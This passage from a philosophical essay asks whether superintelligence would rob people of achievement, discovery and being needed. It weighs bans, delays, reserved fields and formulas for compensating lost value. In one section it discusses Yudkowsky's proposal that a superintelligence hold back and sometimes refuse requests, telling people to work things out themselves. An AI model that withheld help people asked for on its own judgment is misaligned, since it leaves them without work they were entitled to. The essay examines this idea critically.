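On Hurka's theory, that would hardly matter, because he thinks difficulty comes mostly from complexity. Shulman and Bostrom use his account to describe digital "super-achievers", which would pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation or getting distracted. On Bradford's theory, a being that never lost motivation would not need to persevere and so would achieve less. In Hurka's model for scoring achievements, the golfer who won her hole scored 17 because her plan had three levels, and each goal above the lowest level rested on two others. A successful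 plan of the same shape with ten levels would contain 1,023 goals and score 9,217, about 542 times as much. A machine that could carry out such plans would achieve vastly more than people do if Hurka's theory is right, but almost nothing if Bradford's is.

The agents of 2026 do better on competence. An agent that tests an idea, finds that it fails and changes its next step behaves as though it had beliefs about how its actions cause results. Shulman and Bostrom point out that digital minds could clearly have preferences, if preferences are whatever combines with beliefs to best explain goal-directed behaviour. But Bradford treats competence as a form of knowledge, and the recent mathematics gives some reason to doubt that AI systems have it. OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations did not match its formal proof. A system that can't accurately explain its own proof may understand less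 than the proof suggests. A goalkeeper, though, can save a penalty through skill without being able to explain how she knew which way to dive.

A superintelligence could by definition explain its work better than any person, so there would be little reason to doubt its competence. But so little would be hard for it that there would be more reason to doubt whether its work took enough effort to count as an achievement.

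### Digital minds

Many people would also deny that a machine's symphony is an achievement because the machine may not be conscious. If only conscious beings can achieve anything of value, we may be unable to tell whether machines do. *AI and Consciousness* argues that nobody knows whether AI systems could be conscious in the foreseeable future, or will know before people have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, robustly agentic or both, and that companies should already be checking for signs of this.

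Some philosophers doubt that consciousness is required. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that many of her colleagues assume only conscious beings can be well or badly off, and that they need a compelling reason to do so. According to Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hold that desire theories, and theories that list objective goods such as achievement, appear to apply to systems that aren't conscious. Veit thinks they dismiss hedonism too early. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it.

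If achievement could be good for something without experiences, a chess program might benefit from winning a thousand games overnight, which is hard to believe. Defenders of the idea could answer that a chess program is too simple to have aims of its own, but the more they require of a machine's mind, the closer they come to requiring consciousness. It is a more open question whether a machine's achievements could make the world better without benefiting the machine. A perfectionist can value a great symphony, and the skill that went into composing it, without thinking that the work benefited its composer.

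Shulman and Bostrom suppose that digital minds could be conscious, and argue that on most theories of well-being they could be far better off than people given the same resources. If well-being depends on satisfied desires, engineers could give them desires that are always satisfied, such as the desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it depends on knowledge, friendship and virtue, machines could have these to a superhuman degree. Digital minds could also need much less energy than people. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, if the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

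*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) uses the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that get superhuman amounts of well-being from resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper seems to conflate individual minds that outdo any person with large numbers of minds that outweigh people collectively. Perfectionists have particular reason to keep these apart, because at least for those who give the highest achievements extra weight, 120 middling scholars do not add up to one Newton.

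To avoid a conflict between people and digital minds, Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving the super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent of resources and people 0.01 per cent. Someone who wanted the greatest total well-being would think this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. Ordinary people might think it more than 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds could create so much wealth. The compromise would make people rich, but being rich would not make the biologist the first to answer her question.

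### Enhancing people to keep up

People might prefer to keep achieving things themselves by enhancing their own minds. Wang, whom Karlan discusses, warns that brain implants could make achievements easier and so less valuable, but an enhanced mathematician could try to prove harder theorems.

What the implant does matters more. If it supplied the answers, she would be no better off than the biologist. But if it let her hold ten times as much of an argument in mind, she would still have to find the proof, and the implant would have helped her much as years of study do.

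Keeping up with a superintelligence would take a far larger change. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. To match a mind a thousand times as fast as her brain, the mathematician would need hardware that did 99.9% of her thinking. She might keep her memories, her friends and her love of the subject. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a person's psychology might destroy her identity, in which case the achievements would be someone else's.

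Whether an enhanced person's achievements would continue ours seems to depend on how she was enhanced. An adult's achievements belong to the same life as her childhood, even though almost all her abilities have changed, because they changed gradually. Someone who enhanced herself over decades and understood each step could make the same claim to continuity. The claim would be much weaker if technicians had copied her memories into a new mind in one afternoon. This continuity comes in degrees, and machines may have a little of it. They learn from human writing and carry on human projects, so a machine that finished a proof a person had begun would to some extent be continuing her work.

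Enhancement would not help people who declined it. They would be spectators whether the creators were machines or their neighbours' enhanced children, though many would probably feel prouder of the children than of the machines.

### Our own part in it

That pride raises the question of what the pessimist cares about. Suppose two futures contain equally great science and art, made by equally conscious and hard-working creators, but the creators are human in one and machines in the other. Someone who prefers the human future might believe that human achievement is worth more, or might just want their own kind to take part.

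She could find out by considering an example without humans. Suppose another species, on a planet we will never visit, built a superintelligence, and its scientists gave up research and took up gardening. If she thinks the universe lost something valuable, she cares about a kind of achievement wherever it occurs. If she hardly minds, she mostly cares about humans' part in it.

Such attachment isn't irrational. A mother may want her daughter to play the solo at the school concert without thinking the concert will be better for it. According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argues that people have at least a human-relative moral reason to oppose creating beings whose claims on resources would dominate ours. Most governments are similarly more generous to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have defended racial supremacy with arguments of this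 form, so anyone who favours humans over machines with equal moral status should be very careful. The mother's wish seems harmless partly because it doesn't require her to believe the other girls' playing is worthless.

This kind of attachment can give people a reason to want a place in science and art. But it can't make a world in which machines do the work contain less value, so it doesn't support step 4. I suspect many people who feel the worry strongly would hardly mind about the distant gardeners.

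## Forgoing, delaying or restricting superintelligence

Someone who accepts that superintelligence would deprive people of something of final value still has to decide how to respond. She could oppose building it, ask for a delay, or try to keep it out of some parts of life. All of these options have drawbacks, and some would not protect what she wanted to save.

### O'Brien's case for slowing AI

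In *All Play and No Work?*, O'Brien holds that automating work that is valuable for its own sake poses a harder problem than automating work that is merely useful. O'Brien first argues that cheap machine research and art would weaken people's incentives and then their skills. A student who could not expect a job, a fee or an audience would be less likely to spend ten years learning counterpoint, and eventually hardly anyone might be able to teach it.

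The second half is the claim that the mere existence of the machines would undermine the work of people who carried on anyway. O'Brien also rejects games as a replacement, and concludes that there is a prima facie reason to slow AI development.

The two halves of this argument support different policies. If the problem is lost skill, governments could pay people to learn counterpoint, as they already subsidise orchestras, and schools could require some unaided work. Slowing AI would help mainly by giving them time to set this up. If the problem is that the machines exist at all, subsidies can't help. Slowing AI would allow more years of undamaged work, but someone who accepts this half of the argument should prefer never to build the machines.

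The second half is also harder to believe. Go and chess players have lived with stronger machines for years, and a feat performed for its own sake does not seem to lose value because a machine can outdo it. O'Brien's argument is more convincing for research that people do for its results, such as the biologist's.

### Four ways to take pride in work

Cordasco and Véliz ask whether stopping AI would protect what people get from their work. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, they follow the philosopher David Sachs in defining self-esteem as the ability to take pride in one's attainments or advantages. They describe four ways people get it from work, which often occur together.

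A janitor may be proud of supporting his family. Any job that paid enough would let him do that, so his pride has little to do with cleaning. Elena, the narrator of Elena Ferrante's novel *The Story of a New Name*, pursues a career as a writer largely to impress her friend Lila, and her pride collapses when Lila is not impressed. Sherlock Holmes is proud of solving mysteries that hardly anyone else could solve, and would be proud even without an audience. A doctor may be proud of the lives she saves.

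Cordasco and Véliz think AI threatens the janitor's and Elena's kinds of pride most. If a basic income supports his family, the janitor no longer provides for them. If machines consistently write better novels, writing them may lose prestige, though readers might still prefer human novels because humans wrote them. A lawyer whose standing depends on predicting court decisions has less protection, because people don't care whether a correct prediction came from a person. Holmes could enjoy his cases as much as ever, but he would no longer be the only one who could solve them.

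Their case of a radiologist who wants to catch breast cancer early combines the last two kinds. A machine that diagnoses better than she does would serve her goal but remove her part in it. They suggest that if she really cared about the goal, she might feel obliged to lobby for the machine that would put her out of work. She is in the same position as the doctor with the infected patients, who had a loving reason to hand them over.

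### Why a protected job can feel like charity

Cordasco and Véliz consider two policies. Under the first, a society keeps developing AI but does not use it where it would threaten people's professional identity. The janitor keeps his job, but he knows that a machine would clean better and that the state could support his family from the wealth machines produce. His job exists as a favour to him. Cordasco and Véliz think this could humiliate him, even if the policy is well meant, and make him feel that he was living in a simulation.

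One could object that he still mops the floors and his wages still feed his children. They reply that his pride depended on believing the work was necessary, and he can no longer believe this.

Another objection is that people are good at deceiving themselves. The radiologist might persuade herself that the machine was less accurate than its makers claimed, or that patients would never trust it with their lives. Cordasco and Véliz answer that self-esteem is good in itself only when it rests on beliefs that track the truth. Someone who entered Nozick's experience machine to feel needed would be using self-esteem merely as a way to be happy. She would also lose its guidance, since people use it to judge whether they are living as they think they should. Cordasco and Véliz add that people deceive themselves to different degrees. Studies have found less of this bias in Asian samples than in Western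 ones, so a policy that relied on it would protect some people better than others.

The reply about self-deception is convincing, but the one about charity is too general. Marathon organisers exclude bicycles, and runners don't feel that this is a favour to them. The janitor's job is humiliating because the rule protecting it exists only for his sake, since nobody who uses the building cares who cleans it. If parents wanted human teachers because they thought children should learn from people, a rule that kept machines out of classrooms would be for the children, and a teacher could be proud of doing what the parents wanted. Protection therefore works best where people already care who does the work, although human workers need it least there.

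### Why a complete halt is hard to justify

Under the second policy, everybody stops developing AI. Cordasco and Véliz see an advantage in this. If nobody ever builds the machine, the radiologist cannot be sure that it would have outperformed her, so she can be proud of her diagnoses without deceiving herself.

They reject the policy because it is unfeasible and demands too much. A country that banned AI could not make others follow, and they think the United States and China are too divided to agree. Companies also have little incentive to give up profits to protect workers' self-esteem. Even if the world could agree, the policy would preserve work that makes many people unhappy. They cite a 2017 Gallup poll in which about 85 per cent of people did not feel engaged with their jobs, and point out that employees spend their working hours on an institution's goals instead of their own. They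 mention that AI might also reduce suffering, but do not rest their case on this because such promises are hypothetical.

By assumption, a generous superintelligence would keep those promises, so the case against a permanent ban is much stronger than Cordasco and Véliz need. Their point about feasibility is a judgement about present politics, and it does not show that a ban would be wrong if governments could agree on one.

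The advantage they see in a halt would also shrink if people adopted it for the sake of meaning. Voters who banned superintelligence because it would make them redundant could hardly claim not to know whether it would. A doctor who lost a patient to cancer would know that a machine might have saved him, and that her remaining patients needed her partly because of the ban. Her position would be better than the janitor's, because her patients would be really ill. But she could not be proud in quite the way a doctor can be now, when no better care exists.

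Cordasco and Véliz prefer three other sources of self-esteem. People could work with machines designed to complement them, though in one study AI help made radiologists do worse by making them more confident in their wrong judgements. People could also play games, or try to excel as friends, parents and citizens, with time for activities such as citizens' assemblies. Cordasco and Véliz worry that women and minorities might be left to care for others while powerful people played games.

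### Choosing fields to keep for people

A society could exclude AI from some activities without protecting every job. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) suggests that people might choose to do this, as a wealthy family might cook its own dinner even though it could hire a chef. The paper's main example is sport, where superhuman machines have done little harm to human excellence.

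Deciding which other activities to reserve is harder. Ober and Tasioulas think people should be happy to hand over dangerous or demeaning work, and may even be obliged to. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes protecting fundamental skills instead of jobs. Letting a robot clean the carpet or a calculator do the sums seems harmless, but letting a language model choose whom you date or write your first academic essay does not. On this approach, schools would probably need more protection than offices.

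Employers are unlikely to choose the right activities if left to themselves. Ranjit, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, warn that AI may disproportionately affect the tasks that make workers happy or give them a feeling of control. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2013 the jobs that were easiest to automate tended to be those people found less satisfying and meaningful, but that by 2023 this was no longer so, because language models also threatened the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives. Cordasco and Véliz fear that machines will take the meaningful tasks and leave the dreary ones because those are technically harder to automate. A superintelligence would eventually take the dreary ones too, so this is mainly an argument for restrictions in the years before it.

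A family can cook its own dinner without harming anyone, and reserving sport, painting or pure mathematics for people would do little harm. Reserving medicine for people would harm patients if machines were better at it, and some could die. Everyday favours fall in between. If driving a neighbour to the station benefits the driver more than having to ask harms the passenger, a town might reasonably agree to leave such lifts to people. But the agreement would break down once someone running late for a train used the machine instead.

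### A superintelligence that holds back

People could also build a superintelligence that chose to leave some things undone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about the dangers of AI, proposed an early version of this in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay published by January 2009. He starts from Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich society run by benevolent superintelligences called Minds. Its citizens live for about four hundred years and can have nearly anything they ask for. According to Banks, the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, so it sends agents to improve less advanced civilisations.

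Yudkowsky thinks the Minds spoil the story the way Aslan spoils C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Aslan defeats the White Witch, and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes play little part. Any Mind could do the good works of the Culture's human agents better and faster. Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that they already had health, long life and the prospect of growing more intelligent. Would they want new superintelligences created to share their world, or would they prefer to remain the main characters?

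He expects them to prefer the second. He concludes that people with human emotions should not have to compete with superintelligences, so either the machines should stay out of the areas where people compete or new people should have different emotions. Existing people could become more intelligent at a pace that was good for them and decide later what other minds to create. In the meantime, a helpful machine would sometimes answer a request with "No, you figure out how to do it yourself."

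A restricted superintelligence could still cure diseases and leave exploration to people. Yudkowsky thinks that when people need rescuing, the job should be finished as fast as possible. He doubts that preventing suffering could give life lasting meaning, since eventually there would be nobody left to save.

However, exploration and rescue overlap. The biologist's question of why cells stop dividing was basic science, but patients were waiting for the answer, so a generous machine could not leave it to her. Even pure mathematics sometimes helps patients, as compressed sensing did with MRI scans. To be sure that leaving a theorem to people would harm nobody, the machine would probably have to work out the theorem and its uses first. It could then keep quiet, and a mathematician could still be the first human to prove the theorem. Whether that is enough depends on how much, if at all, an alien's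 earlier discovery of penicillin would diminish Fleming's achievement.

A reader of the essay also objected that, out of six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind immediately, and everyone else would then live in that person's shadow. The machine could limit how quickly people became more intelligent, but the reader thought it "an odd moral stance" to restrict one person's intelligence because others were not ready. A second reader argued that people need something like the Minds to protect them from would-be conquerors. A machine that held back could still provide that protection, but it would then have a large part in deciding what happened.

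### The five courses compared

The table shows how each course would affect five goods that people fear losing. "Freely" means building superintelligence without special limits on what it does for people.

| Course | Being first | Difficulty | Being needed | Contact with reality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build it | Kept, except where existing AI gets there first | Kept | Kept, because serious needs remain | Kept | Kept, without the best teacher |
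| Delay it | Kept for now | Kept for now | Kept for now | Kept for now | Kept, with a better teacher later |
| Keep it out of chosen fields | Kept there, if everyone obeys the rule | Kept there | Kept only where someone forgoes better help | Kept there | Kept |
| Build one that holds back | Kept among humans, if the machine keeps quiet | Kept | Kept for small needs | Mostly kept, within limits the machine sets | Kept, with help on request |
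| Build it freely | Lost in nearly everything important | Kept in chosen projects | Kept where people want a particular person | Partly lost, since machines bring about most results | Open to anyone who makes the effort |

People can still understand things whichever course is taken, so understanding gives little reason to prefer one over another, unless people would stop making the effort. People can be needed for something serious only if they do without the machine's help, so anyone who wants to keep that has to accept that some people will stay ill or poor as a result. The choice of course matters most for being first to discover something, and a mathematician who cared mostly about that would do well with a machine that held back.

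Two entries in the table depend on disputed claims. If O'Brien is right that the mere existence of the machines undermines human work, the two restricted courses preserve much less than the table suggests. A ban on superintelligence alone would also leave in place the AI systems of 2026, which have already proved some theorems that mathematicians had hoped to prove first. A ban would have to cover those systems too to fully preserve the chance of being first.

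### How much the other goods would have to grow

To compare building freely with never building, one can ask how much better the rest of life would have to become. Let a person's life now be worth 1 in total, and let *s* be the share of that value which superintelligence threatens, such as the value of discovery and of being needed. Let *f* be the fraction of that share which people would actually lose. The threatened goods would then be worth *s*(1 − *f*). The other goods, such as love, pleasure and health, are worth 1 − *s* now. If they grow by a factor *g*, the new life is as good as the old one when

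(1 − *s*)*g* + *s*(1 − *f*) = 1, which gives *g* = 1 + *sf*/(1 − *s*).

If the threatened goods make up 30 per cent of life's value and people lose half of them, *g* is 1 + 0.15/0.7, or about 1.21, so the rest of life has to become about 21 per cent better. If they make up 60 per cent and people lose four fifths of them, *g* is 1 + 0.48/0.4 = 2.2, so the rest of life has to become more than twice as good. That would be hard to achieve for people who already have loving families and good health, though perhaps not for somebody in chronic pain.

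We can also use the formula to estimate the value of a restriction. If a machine that held back reduced the second person's loss from four fifths to three tenths, the other parts of her life would have to improve by only 45 per cent to compensate. She would have to weigh this against any benefits she lost because of the restriction.

Longer life makes the requirement easier to meet. Even if the other goods did not improve, the first person would break even by living about 18 per cent longer, to 94 instead of 80. The second would need to live to about 154. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years, which someone who cares about the shape of a life may reject.

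Optimists would put *f* low and *g* high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which replies to Conti's pessimism, predicts that AI will inspire ambitious people to new heights in science and art. Less compulsory work could also leave more time for family, friendship, learning and public service. But in the formula, the threatened goods are separate from the rest. If friendships depend partly on people needing each other's help, as they seem to have at the public fountains in Sellero, then people being needed less would also reduce some of the other goods.

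A perfectionist who gives great discoveries lexical priority will reject this calculation, since she thinks no value of *g* is high enough. The formula approaches her view as *s* approaches 1, because 1 − *s* shrinks toward zero and *g* becomes very large. She would still have to explain why human discovery has this priority and the life of a child with malaria does not.

### Lives, consent and reversibility

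If superintelligence would save lives, more people would die if it were delayed. Suppose it would prevent 10 million deaths a year and each person saved would live another thirty years. A one-year delay would then lose 300 million years of life. But suppose superintelligence would also take 15 per cent of the value out of everybody's year, as in the first example. For 8 billion people, a one-year delay would preserve as much value as 1.2 billion years of life. Counting the deaths therefore reduces the improvement in other goods needed to make up for that loss only from 21 per cent to about 16 per cent.

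Many people will distrust a calculation in which the deaths of 10 million people make so little difference. They may think that smaller losses to billions of people cannot add up to a reason for letting anyone die. If they are right, lost meaning could never justify delaying a machine that was safe and ready to save lives. A pessimist can reply that losing one's vocation is much worse than a minor harm such as a headache, and that societies already accept some deaths for other benefits, as when they let people drive. This reply has some force, but most people who die on the roads chose to use them.

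Building superintelligence and forgoing it would each impose something on people who had not consented. If superintelligence exists, a mathematician who dislikes it can refuse its proofs, but she cannot get back the chance to be needed or to prove something first. If nobody builds it, a man with an incurable disease cannot get the cure. The patient seems to have the stronger complaint, because he would lose his life while she would keep most of what is good in hers. A group of people could agree to live without superintelligence, and their nurse would be needed again as long as nobody left for treatment. But their children would not have agreed to this.

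Banning superintelligence is easier to undo than building it. No generation can bind its successors, so forgoing superintelligence permanently would in practice mean a delay that each generation chose to renew. But once machines have published the answers to the great open questions, nobody can reopen those questions. Yudkowsky gives a related reason for designing the first superintelligence without sentience, because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of sentient mind. Deaths during a delay are also irreversible, though, so reversibility favours waiting only if people expect to learn something in the meantime. Researchers could repeat the refugee experiment with useless jobs in a few months. But a delay could not show whether people born after work has ended still miss being needed, because only a society that had already automated its work could learn that.

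Delay would do little for the transition generation unless the change also became more gradual. Scripter worries about losses that are rapid and widespread. If self-driving lorries replaced every driver within two years, it would hardly matter to the drivers whether those years began in 2030 or 2050. If the replacement took thirty years, most drivers could retire and few young people would take up the job expecting to keep it. Anyone convinced by Scripter's argument should therefore care more about the speed of the change than about its date.

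### The reasons people give for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and controllably. Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of the institute's newsletter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) said the signatories wanted a ban until the technology was safe to deploy.

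The note accompanying the *Statement on Superintelligence* lists the signatories' concerns, including economic obsolescence, disempowerment, threats to national security, possible extinction, and losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) also mentions mass unemployment. Obsolescence and loss of dignity come closest to the worry about meaning, but the note does not list meaning, purpose or achievement.

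Some advocates want a lasting ban because of the risk of extinction, but have suggested using anger at job losses to win support for it. The AI companies' warnings are also about losing control, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* finds it paradoxical that they give these warnings while racing to build machines that surpass people in every intellectual capacity.

The worry about meaning comes up more often in discussions of work. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that losing jobs would cause a crisis of purpose that income and leisure could not fully fix. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* treats the loss of meaning, identity and purpose as a harm in its own right, and warns that people might feel useless even if they kept their jobs.

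Campaigners have good reason to put extinction first, since nobody's life has any meaning if everyone is dead. But preventing extinction and preserving meaning call for different bans. The signatories' ban could end once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public accepted it. A voter worried about the biologist's work could still refuse consent then, because a safe machine would answer the biologist's question just as quickly as a dangerous one.
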